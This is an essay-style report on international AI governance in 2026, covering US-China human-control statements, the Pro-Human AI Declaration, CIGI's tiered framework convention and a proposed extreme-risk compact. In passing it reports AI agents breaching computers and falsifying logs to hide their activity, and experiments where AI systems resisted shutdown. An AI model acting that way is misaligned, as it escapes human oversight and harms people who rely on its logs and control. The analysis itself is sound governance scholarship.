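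Evaluators' independence is weak when a company can withdraw their access, because those who publish unfavorable findings may lose it. Giving access remains voluntary in the United States. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may give the government up to 30 days with certain models before release, but the order does not state that the government should use the time to evaluate their safety. A treaty could require developers to give access and let several states choose the evaluators. Developers would object, with some reason, that each additional person with access increases the risk of theft.

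Publishing the evidence is also difficult, because scientists normally check one another's work by reading the details, and the details of a successful test on pathogens might help someone make a pathogen. Software security uses staged disclosure, which is a partial answer. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. Developers did something similar in 2026 when they limited their most capable cyber models to selected organisations, which used them to find and fix weaknesses.

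Nobody can repair a biological vulnerability so quickly, and some details may have to stay secret indefinitely. Evaluators could publish their conclusion, their confidence in it and a general account of the method, while vetted scientists from several countries examined the rest. Their work would be harder to check than ordinary science, and countries without a scientist in the group would have to trust its findings. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so many would have to rely on the group. The founding resolution has no procedure for handling secret evidence.

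Agreement also takes time. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This precautionary argument, which the proposed Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges takes further, is in tension with the work of a body whose influence depends on consensus. Provisional measures can reduce that tension. World trade law already allows them for food safety and for animal and plant health. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, a state may restrict imports based on what it knows, but it must seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

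For GPT-5.6 Sol, such a rule might require stronger security and incident reporting for six months while evaluators closed the loopholes and repeated the test. The burden would be limited and reversible, which would help justify it at every step of a proportionality test. But if the measure lapsed automatically, a developer could escape it by withholding data for six months, so the period would have to pause while evaluators waited for access.

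## The United States and China: an agreed principle of human control

The United States has refused to give international bodies authority over AI but has been willing to deal with China directly. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to the American Treasury Secretary, Donald Trump and Xi extended the principle to military decisions in general, though neither government included this in a published text.

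### A sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement about nuclear weapons before.

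A readout is one government's summary of a meeting. China published its own, which echoed the point according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, so the understanding rests on two matching summaries. An informal document can bind a state. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers had created obligations for Qatar and Bahrain, but those minutes contained commitments. The Lima sentence only expresses the leaders' opinion that human control is needed, so it is best read as a political statement that either country could abandon without breaking international law.

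The sentence does not define "control" or "decision". It does not mention AI, so it is technology-neutral and would also cover a mechanical device that fired missiles when it sensed an explosion. It also has no provision for verification, which would be difficult. Nuclear command software is among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and an inspector who saw an approved version could not be sure that engineers would keep it in place.

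The most important omission is decision-support software, which sorts radar and satellite data, estimates what an enemy is doing or recommends a response. The sentence allows such software because a person still makes the decision. American policy at the time was broader. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that the Biden administration wanted a human "in the loop" for informing decisions on nuclear use as well as for executing them. That would cover the analysts who tell a president whether an attack is under way, but the two leaders agreed only about the decision itself.

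### Why both sides could accept it

Sullivan said that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes him as calling human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. The presidents did not have to decide which techniques counted as AI, set a capability threshold, or let foreigners into their command centres. Each also had a personal reason to agree, since few leaders would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without their approval.

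A restriction that imposes so small a burden easily passes a proportionality test, but it may not change what anyone does. It is mainly valuable as a precedent, because two rivals that disagreed about export controls on chips still agreed in public that some decisions should be made by people.

Self-interest also partly makes up for the lack of inspections, because a government that let software launch its missiles would be endangering itself. That incentive is weakest in a crisis, because a government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders may want retaliation to go ahead without them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s, though by most accounts a few officers remained in the chain of command.

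Russia took no part in the Lima statement, but it joined the United States and China at a three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The leaders declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

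### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, names Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, as the delegation leaders. Their rank gives the dialogue senior backing, but because both men handle economic policy, it is easier for either side to trade a safety measure for a concession on tariffs or chips.

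Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account afterward. The September entries below follow the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The last row covers the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
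| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | People must take part in military decisions | AI must stay under human control, with no specific military limits |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text keeps "AI". The difference is only one of vocabulary for now, but it could cause trouble in a treaty. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government could later claim that the channel did not cover less capable systems.

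The leaders also differed in tone. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi called for AI to be "always under human control". By the time Trump left Shenzhen, he was saying that he and Xi both thought guardrails were good.

Neither government has published a threshold for using the incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have met Triolo's test, but it is less clear that it would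 have met Chan's. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, and a channel between Washington and Beijing might not cover that incident.

Triolo also points out that a government can only pass on what it knows, so each would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A warning has some value even without agreed procedures, because it could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But to send one, a government would have to admit that a domestic company has lost control of something.

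### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November about his aims for the dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri likewise argued in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

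Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", and that AI should not authorise major operations by itself (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to human control of AI in general and does not mention limits on military systems.

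Bessent's version is much broader than the Lima sentence, because armies already use AI to analyse drone footage and intelligence. It is also less well supported, since it depends on one official's television interview.

The exchange due by November was a separate meeting. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and that preparations were under way through the trade mechanism. It is unclear from public reports whether the meeting took place that day or what it produced.

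### Approving, understanding and stopping

"Human control" can mean that a person approves an action, that the person understands enough to refuse it, or that someone can stop the system. Approval alone would easily satisfy both the Lima sentence and Bessent's remark.

Suppose a targeting program gives an officer a list of 300 proposed strikes, and her commander wants an answer within an hour, which leaves her 12 seconds for each. The program is right 95% of the time, so about 15 of the targets are mistakes, perhaps including a school that used to be a barracks. In 12 seconds she can read an address and a confidence score, but she cannot check what the building is used for now. She approves all 300, so the program made the choices even though a human was involved in every decision.

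This case is simplified, but the pressure is real. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or escalate a war. Bessent's remark leaves room for even less control than the officer had, since it is unclear whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation.

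A person needs time, and evidence they can judge, to understand enough to refuse. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He would have had much less basis for doubting the warning if a program had reduced the same data to "attack, 98% probability".

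This kind of control takes a lot of time. If the officer in the example needed ten minutes for each target, the list would take her 50 hours, or take 50 officers an hour. Rivals who have bought AI for its speed will be reluctant to give that speed up, which may be why they can agree more easily that a human must be involved than on how. A state could at least test its own arrangements by slipping known mistakes into the recommendations during exercises and counting how many its officers reject. If they reject almost none, they are approving recommendations without effectively checking them.

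Stopping a system requires a working mechanism, someone with the authority to use it, and a way of knowing when to use it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so an operator who relied on those logs might have seen no reason to intervene. With nuclear weapons, the stop must also come before launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. In practice, this means switching off the software that advises the president. Doing so is safe only if trained analysts can still do the work without the software, and a government that has let those analysts go may not dare to switch it off.

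People may not be able to keep all three kinds of control as systems improve. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity maintaining control of a system a thousand times smarter than people. If he is right, people would probably first lose the ability to understand and refuse, though somebody might still be able to approve each action with no real basis for doing so.

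### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

A coalition of American groups published a much more demanding account of human control on 4 March 2026. The coalition included faith groups, labour unions, progressive campaigners and conservative media figures, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34 principles under five themes and names Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the supporters.

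The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for people to have the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". "Capacity" is the important word, because the officer with 300 targets had the authority to refuse every one but could not tell which ones she should refuse.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also calls for mechanisms that let operators shut powerful systems down promptly. Another of its principles bars developers from designing AI that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The ban on designing AI that can control such weapons goes beyond the Lima sentence, because it concerns what engineers may build as well as who takes the final decision. But a rule about design has the same weakness as the purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a system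 resisted shutdown, as some did in the experiments that the UN panel described, its developer could truthfully say that nobody had designed it to do so.

The declaration would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. This is a strict form of precaution, because developers would have to wait while the evidence was inconclusive, and a few respected dissenters might be enough to keep them waiting. The text does not specify who would judge whether a consensus existed, or whose public would have to agree. An American poll would hardly represent the views of people in China or Kenya, who would face the same danger. The declaration is a civil society statement and binds nobody, though Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with a similar aim.

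### Who holds the controls

An off switch gives power to whoever can use it, and so does the ability to direct a very capable system. Critics of the aim of human control worry that achieving it would put that power in very few hands.

Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991 Soviet officers refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. An army of AI systems that reliably obeyed its commander would remove this check on rulers. Better technical control of AI would then make a dictatorship easier to establish and harder to overthrow. Human rights law would still protect the dignity of people living under the dictatorship, but they might be unable to enforce that law.

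The Lima sentence does not protect against this, because control by one person would satisfy it. In the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The officers who receive the order check that it is authentic, but they have no formal role in judging whether it is wise.

The objection means that a rule on human control has to specify which humans have control. It does not show that people should give up control, since an AI system that answered to nobody would not return power to the public. The declaration partly specifies who should have control. Avoiding concentrated power is one of its five themes, and it calls for highly autonomous systems whose controllability is not obvious to have independent overseers with authority to prohibit and override. These overseers could restrain a company, but they would be less able to restrain the government that appointed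 them.

One remedy is to separate the power to use a system from the power to stop it. Missile crews already work in pairs so that no officer can launch alone. A law could similarly require several bodies to act together to direct a frontier system, while letting any one of them halt it. The drawback is that one body could, by mistake or for political advantage, halt a system that ran a hospital or a power grid. Making each halt lapse unless a court confirmed it within days would limit that damage. This could work inside one country but would be hard to extend to the United States and China, since neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

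## The proposed Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges: restrictions scaled to risk

The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges is a proposed treaty under which international restrictions on an AI system would depend on how dangerous the system is. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published it as a discussion paper in 2024. It is a preliminary design by four researchers, who leave many details open.

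Washington and Beijing have agreed that people should control AI but have not settled how much risk is too much. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments settle this by setting levels of risk and attaching a restriction to each.

The main treaty would set three aims: to share AI's benefits worldwide, to reduce its global risks, and to make decisions about its future legitimately. Detailed duties would follow in separate agreements under it, called protocols. Cass-Beggs and colleagues sketch nine, on subjects including access to AI tools, military uses and the possible emergence of sentient AI. They want governments to start with a protocol on public safety, covering AI used as a weapon and loss of human control. These harms could kill millions or even billions of people and might be only a few years away. Rival states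 also share an interest in preventing them, so this protocol may be easier to negotiate than one on redistributing income.

### The safety protocol's principles

The protocol would require any global restriction to be proportionate to risk, meaning likelihood times severity. The restriction would have to protect reliably against a global catastrophe, with an adequate margin of error, and otherwise interfere as little as possible with innovation, prosperity, privacy and liberty. States should accept a global risk only if the global benefits justify it.

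Scaling restrictions to the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity is what regulators mean by proportionality. The rule about interfering as little as possible resembles the necessity test that judges apply, but a milder measure counts as an alternative only if it also provides reliable safety and the required safety margin. The rule about benefits reverses the final weighing in the judges' test, because somebody would have to show that the AI system, rather than the restriction, does enough good to justify the harm it might cause.

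States that joined could not let anyone under their effective control develop or use a system that posed an unacceptable risk, unless the international community had authorised it. They would also have to enforce common standards and cooperate with checks on AI facilities in their territory.

### Four tiers

Tier-one systems pose a negligible risk to global public safety, and states do not coordinate restrictions on them. Each government decides whether to regulate them.

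Everyone who develops or uses a tier-two system, where the risk is "manageable", needs a licence. National authorities could issue the licences, but they would apply common standards. These might include an outside safety evaluation and enough security to stop determined thieves from copying the model.

Tier three is confusingly labelled "tolerable", although its systems are more dangerous than those in tier two. Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run tier-three systems. With this restriction, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want to remove the race between companies or countries, which gives each a reason to cut corners on safety.

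In tier four the risk is unacceptable, and nobody may develop the system, not even the laboratory. This ban would end once safety methods had reduced the risk to a tolerable level.

A political council would decide where the boundaries lie, and a scientific commission would estimate each system's risk. An agency would write the standards, accredit national licensing bodies and monitor compliance, while an adjudicator would settle disputes. This division separates the political choice of how much risk to accept from the question of how much risk a system poses. People often confuse the two, but the second is a matter of fact, even if nobody yet knows the answer.

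Cass-Beggs and colleagues test the design on two futures. In one, AI advances slowly and researchers learn to control it, so the laboratory has little to do and the ban stays unused. In the other, AI advances quickly but methods for controlling it do not. Many advanced systems then move to the laboratory, which itself refrains from training the most powerful models it could. In 2026 the UN panel found that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, which is closer to the second future.

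The tiers do not fully implement the protocol's own principles. They sort systems by risk alone, and the suggested licence conditions include no test of benefit. A company could therefore get a licence for a system that poses a small global risk, even if the system's purpose is to write better advertisements. Only the laboratory would have to show that the potential global benefits justified its work.

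The commission would also have to assign the most dangerous systems to a tier before anyone trains them. With nothing to test, it would have to rely on forecasts and on proxies such as training compute, which have the weaknesses already seen in the EU's threshold. The laboratory would have no competitors, but it would hold the most capable AI in the world, which would give great power to whoever controlled it. CIGI's list of possible protocols includes one on preventing such concentrations of power, but the safety protocol would come first.

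### A benchmark from nuclear power

Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not attach a probability to any tier. They suggest that governments look at how much risk other dangerous industries tolerate. Their one example is nuclear power, where plants typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year.

That limit applies to each reactor. The world has about 440 power reactors, so if each only just met the limit, one would suffer severe core damage about every 23 years. If a limit were set for each AI system, the risks would add up in the same way. Ten systems, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, would together create an annual risk of about one in 1,000, or nearly one in ten over a century.

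Severe core damage can also occur without killing anyone. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted, but the containment building held in most of the radioactive material. There may be nothing comparable to contain an AI system that has escaped human control. If a government used one in 10,000 as its limit for human extinction, it would accept the same risk of extinction that the nuclear industry accepts for a ruined reactor.

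Nuclear engineers calculate their figure by breaking the plant down into pumps, valves and power supplies, whose failure rates they know from long use, and combining those rates. If the main cooling fails once in 100 years, and the backup fails one time in 100 when operators need it, both should fail together once in 10,000 years.

This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. They were not at Fukushima in 2011, where an earthquake cut off the outside power supply and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators. Cores have melted in five large power reactors, three of them at Fukushima, over roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. This rate of about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years is worse than the benchmark.

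AI researchers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. AI safeguards may also fail together, because a model that could deceive the people testing it might deceive the people monitoring it after release. Multiplying the two failure rates would then make the model look much safer than it is.

### Eight billion people and a small probability

Suppose an AI system's only danger is that it might kill all eight billion people. If the probability of that is one in a million per year, the expected harm is 8,000 deaths per year. At one in 10,000, it is 800,000 deaths per year.

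To turn these figures into restrictions, the council would have to set numerical boundaries for the tiers. The boundaries below are invented for illustration, with the nuclear benchmark as the limit of tolerable risk.

| Tier | Chance per year of killing everyone | Expected deaths a year | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Below 1 in 10 million | Under 800 | None coordinated |
| Two | From 1 in 10 million to just under 1 in 100,000 | 800 to 80,000 | Licence |
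| Three | From 1 in 100,000 to just under 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 to 800,000 | International laboratory only |
| Four | 1 in 10,000 or more | 800,000 or more | Prohibition |

A system with a probability of one in a million needs a licence. At one in 10,000, nobody may build it.

Suppose the commission asks ten experts to estimate the risk. Nine say one in a million, and the tenth says one in 10,000. The median is one in a million, which puts the system in tier two. The average is about one in 92,000, because the single high estimate outweighs the other nine, and this puts the system in tier three. If the commission uses the most pessimistic estimate, the system falls into tier four. The method of combining the same ten estimates therefore determines whether the system is licensed or banned.

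Where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the commission to produce a reasonable range of risk estimates and regulators to be guided by the most conservative ones. They expect this to encourage developers to improve the science of measuring risk, since better evidence could move a system to a lower tier.

The rule does give developers that incentive, but it also makes a system's tier depend on which estimates the commission considers reasonable. If the commission rejects the tenth expert's estimate as unreasonable, the system drops two tiers. Governments and companies would therefore fight over who sat on the commission, and a government could stop a rival's project by getting just one pessimist appointed.

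### What expected deaths leave out

Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, more than the 800,000 expected deaths in the example, so traffic is the worse problem by expected deaths alone. Few people would accept that conclusion, and their reluctance is more than discomfort with large numbers.

An expected toll is an average over many trials. It is a good guide for an insurer with a million customers, who can pay for one house fire out of the other customers' premiums. Humanity has only one world, so it can't offset the loss in this way. The example system would kill nobody in almost every year and might kill everyone in one year, so the expected 800,000 deaths would never occur in any single year.

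Engineers can also learn from a fatal road crash to improve cars, and courts can compensate the families, but after an extinction nobody is left to correct the mistake. The calculation also counts only people alive now, although the safety protocol requires consideration for future generations. If future generations count, the last death matters far more than the one before it, because it also prevents every later life.

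An expected-value calculation can in theory include all this, because an analyst could assign a much greater loss to extinction than eight billion deaths. But if she includes, say, a trillion future people, an annual extinction probability of one in a billion gives an expected loss of 1,000 future lives a year, and almost any restriction looks proportionate. The answer would then depend on a guess about the distant future multiplied by a guess about the probability of extinction.

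### Precaution as a permission and as a duty

The precautionary principle lets a government act without a reliable probability but, on its weaker reading, doesn't require it to. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2001 asbestos dispute in which the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a qualified and respected source. The one pessimist among ten might therefore be enough to defend a restriction, but not to require one.

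The stronger reading of the precautionary principle makes action a duty, and some versions also require whoever creates a danger to prove that the activity is safe. The UN General Assembly's 1982 World Charter for Nature states that activities should not proceed where their potential harms are not fully understood. In a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, supported shifting the burden of proof on the practical ground that the party causing the danger may hold most of the information about it. This is true of AI developers. But in 2010, in a case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the Court said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty in dispute.

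Druzin and colleagues argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction. In their view, precaution has become a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment. They also rely on the duty to protect life, which the European Court of Human Rights applied in the Istanbul rubbish-tip case. Under UN guidance from 2019, that duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats, and a state can violate it even if nobody dies. It also protects people abroad who are endangered by activities on the state's territory.

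Both steps are open to dispute. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. The UN guidance endorses a precautionary approach, but in a passage about the environment and climate change. In a 2022 case brought by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered harm that rising seas might cause in 10 to 15 years. But it found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders.

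Even if Druzin and colleagues are right about the law, states would still choose how to fulfil the duty, and a good licensing system might be enough. Their argument therefore supports the protocol's second tier much better than its fourth.

### Sunstein's objection and his exception

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the precautionary principle in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He thought that a strong version would be paralysing because it would forbid every option, including regulation and doing nothing, since each carries some risk. But as Druzin and colleagues point out, he made an exception that opponents of AI regulation tend to overlook. Under his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", regulators may insist on a large margin of safety against a possible catastrophe to which nobody can assign a probability, though they should choose the cheapest way to achieve it.

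This principle avoids the calculation in the example. A regulator would compare only the worst outcome of building the system with the worst outcome of banning it, and extinction is worse than a delay. The principle works well when only one of the choices could end in catastrophe. But a very capable AI system might also stop an engineered pandemic, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues list help with other catastrophic risks among the benefits that governments should consider. If both building and banning could lead to disaster, the regulator needs the missing probabilities to judge which disaster is more likely.

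Critics also complain that precaution can justify anything, since people can imagine almost any technology causing a catastrophe. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave a partial answer in an advisory opinion on deep seabed mining, applying precaution where there were "plausible indications of potential risks". A purely imagined catastrophe does not meet that standard, but experiments in which AI systems violate safety instructions to avoid shutdown probably do. The standard only helps regulators decide which dangers to consider, and they still have to decide how strict to be.

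### Benefits that a ban would delay

The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while experts disagree about whether it poses an existential risk. He would postpone regulation meant to prevent extinction until regulators know more. Castro and McLaughlin, writing for an American technology think tank, similarly warn that precaution based on exaggerated fears would reduce economic growth and social progress.

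Postponement is risky because it may be too late by the time regulators know more. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive proof in the 1991 climate negotiations, when the science was less settled than it is now.

The point about benefits is harder to answer, because people die when a cure is delayed. Suppose the system in the example would also save 900,000 people a year by speeding up medical research. If its annual chance of killing everyone is one in a million, a ban prevents 8,000 expected deaths a year but results in 900,000 deaths that the system would have prevented. If the chance is one in 10,000, the ban prevents 800,000 expected deaths a year, which is still fewer. If expected deaths are all that matter, the ban isn't justified on either expert's estimate.

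A defender of the ban could reply that the estimates may be wrong. If the true probability were one in 5,000, the expected toll would be 1.6 million a year, and the ban would do more good than harm. The experts' estimates already differ by a factor of 100, so an error by a factor of two would not be surprising. This is the argument for the protocol's margin of error. But a wide enough margin would rule out any system, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not specify how wide it should be.

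The defender could also argue that extinction is irreversible, but so are the deaths of patients during the ban. A better reply is that the ban gives up only the benefits that permitted systems can't provide. If a specialised medical model in tier two could save 850,000 of the 900,000, the ban would result in 50,000 deaths a year, and even the estimate of one in 10,000 would easily justify it. Whether safer systems can provide most of the benefits may therefore matter as much as the probability of catastrophe, and researchers can actually study it.

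### Who may accept a risk for everyone

According to Cass-Beggs and colleagues, a small and unrepresentative group of people in rich countries decides which AI systems to develop and release. Everyone shares the risk of extinction, including people who have never been online and so gain much less from AI. In 2023, 37% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe.

The protocol would therefore leave decisions about global risks to "a legitimate and globally representative process". Its council could also hold deliberative assemblies. The proposal doesn't settle how the council would vote, and each obvious rule has a serious drawback. Unanimity would let one government keep a cure from the rest of the world, and majority voting would let some countries expose others to a risk of death that they had voted against. One vote per country would give Tuvalu, with about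 10,000 people, as much weight as India, while votes in proportion to population would give India and China together about a third of the total. People not yet born would have no vote under any of these rules.

Governments already accept some risks on behalf of people in other countries. The Soviet Union built the Chernobyl reactor without asking Sweden, and the 1986 accident there contaminated Swedish pastures. Swedes survived and could complain, and other countries changed their safety rules, so consent in advance mattered less than it would for a disaster that left nobody able to object.

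A treaty binds only the states that join it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt the protocol first, but they want it to apply everywhere eventually, so that no country can impose an unacceptable risk on the others. If the core group used sanctions against a country that hadn't joined, it would be imposing its rules on people who had never agreed to them. The group's best defence is that endangering others requires more consent from those affected than stopping someone from endangering others does. This argument is persuasive when a factory is poisoning a river, but less so if the prohibited AI system would have saved the lives of the sanctioned country's own citizens.

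### A framework first, with details later

CIGI chose a framework convention so that governments could agree quickly on aims and take up the hard subjects one at a time. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) compares this form with the usual alternative, a separate, more detailed treaty on each subject.

The convention's proponents fear that separate treaties would split the world. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead, while China and countries in the global South wrote a treaty requiring shared benefits and stricter safety measures. A vague common text could keep both groups in the same talks. Like the Council of Europe's committee, the proponents worry that detailed duties might be premature. They add that hurried ones could last for decades because treaties are hard to amend.

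The disadvantage of a framework convention is that its duties can stay vague. Villalobos and Maas warn that some governments will treat the minimum requirements as sufficient, and that protocols can take many years. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement took effect 11 and 22 years after the climate convention, and the two main protocols to the biodiversity convention took effect 10 and 21 years after it. Villalobos and Maas cite the international lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who sees the choice of a framework as a sign of political stalemate, which makes a strong protocol unlikely to follow soon.

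The ozone treaties are the exception. The Montreal Protocol took effect within four months of its parent convention. By the time governments negotiated it, scientists had reported the hole over Antarctica, and the few companies that made most of the harmful chemicals could develop substitutes. Frontier AI also has few leading producers, but it has no agreed measurement of the danger comparable to the ozone hole, and no proven substitute that offers the same abilities with less risk.

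The World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions, asked for a UN framework convention on AI, with the climate treaty as one precedent. Some observers doubt that a single treaty is realistic. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead predicted a "regime complex", meaning several institutions that each handle part of the subject. The arrangements of 2026 look more like that prediction. They include a European treaty, an EU law, a UN panel and a channel between Washington and Beijing. CIGI's plan could use some of them, since its institutions may be new or adapted from existing ones. The UN panel could do some of the commission's scientific work, but it would need a new mandate to recommend a tier.

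Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention, with detailed duties wherever states already agree and vague ones elsewhere. It would list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and have an institution check compliance from the start. CIGI's early safety protocol serves part of the same purpose, but CIGI sets no deadlines. It also suggests that, if this would speed up agreement on the main treaty, the convention could set up only a conference of the members and leave any other institution to the protocols. If the safety protocol then stalled, the convention would have principles about proportionate restrictions but no body to assign a system to a tier.

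A deadline cannot make governments agree, so Villalobos and Maas also propose economic incentives. States might have to comply with the treaty's standards to gain access to other members' markets or to certain benefits of AI. This could attract governments that care little about extinction. But it would also withhold some of AI's benefits from people whose governments refused to join, even though CIGI wants the treaty to serve all of humanity.

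## The proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks: a narrow set of binding duties

The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks is a proposed agreement under which governments would adopt a few common safeguards against the worst dangers of AI and keep their own rules for everything else. Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, set it out in a 90-page report, *The Essential Convergence*. The group launched the report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the day the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened there.

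The Compact would cover only the most powerful models and would have no central regulator, whereas CIGI's framework convention would sort all AI systems into tiers and rely on several institutions. In *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, Greminger (2026) called the Compact "a rather light form of regulation". He directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which co-hosted the launch. A paper published the same month by another co-host, the ICT4Peace Foundation, argues that the duties on extreme risk should be legally binding, and that most countries will accept them only in return for access to AI.

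### Seven principles and five pillars

Strategic Foresight Group puts four principles first. The human-centric principle makes the "protection of humanity and human dignity" the primary objective. Technological neutrality means that safeguards apply regardless of method, architecture or tool. Interoperability would let national systems exchange information and align their risk categories. Mutual cooperation covers joint work on prevention, incidents and crises. The group adds proportional risk governance, scientific integrity and shared responsibility as complementary principles.

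The first principle combines humanity and dignity into one aim, but they can conflict. For example, a government could read every question its citizens put to a chatbot to find people planning to make a pathogen. This might protect humanity, but it would severely harm privacy and therefore dignity. Judges would normally use proportionality to settle such a conflict, but the group lists it among the complements without defining it.

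Much of the group's reasoning is precautionary, although precaution is not on the list. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) quotes a passage asking whether any risk to the survival of civilisation "should be tolerated at all". In another passage, the group declines to estimate the probability of catastrophe and instead asks whether developers can confidently show that dangerous dynamics in their systems die out faster than they spread.

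Epidemiologists use a similar idea, the average number of people each patient infects. Suppose each computer that a rogue AI agent takes over leads on average to 0.8 further takeovers. An outbreak that begins with 100 computers spreads to 80 more, then 64, and ends after reaching about 500 computers in all. If the average is 1.2 instead, the tenth round of takeovers alone adds about 620 computers, and the outbreak keeps growing.

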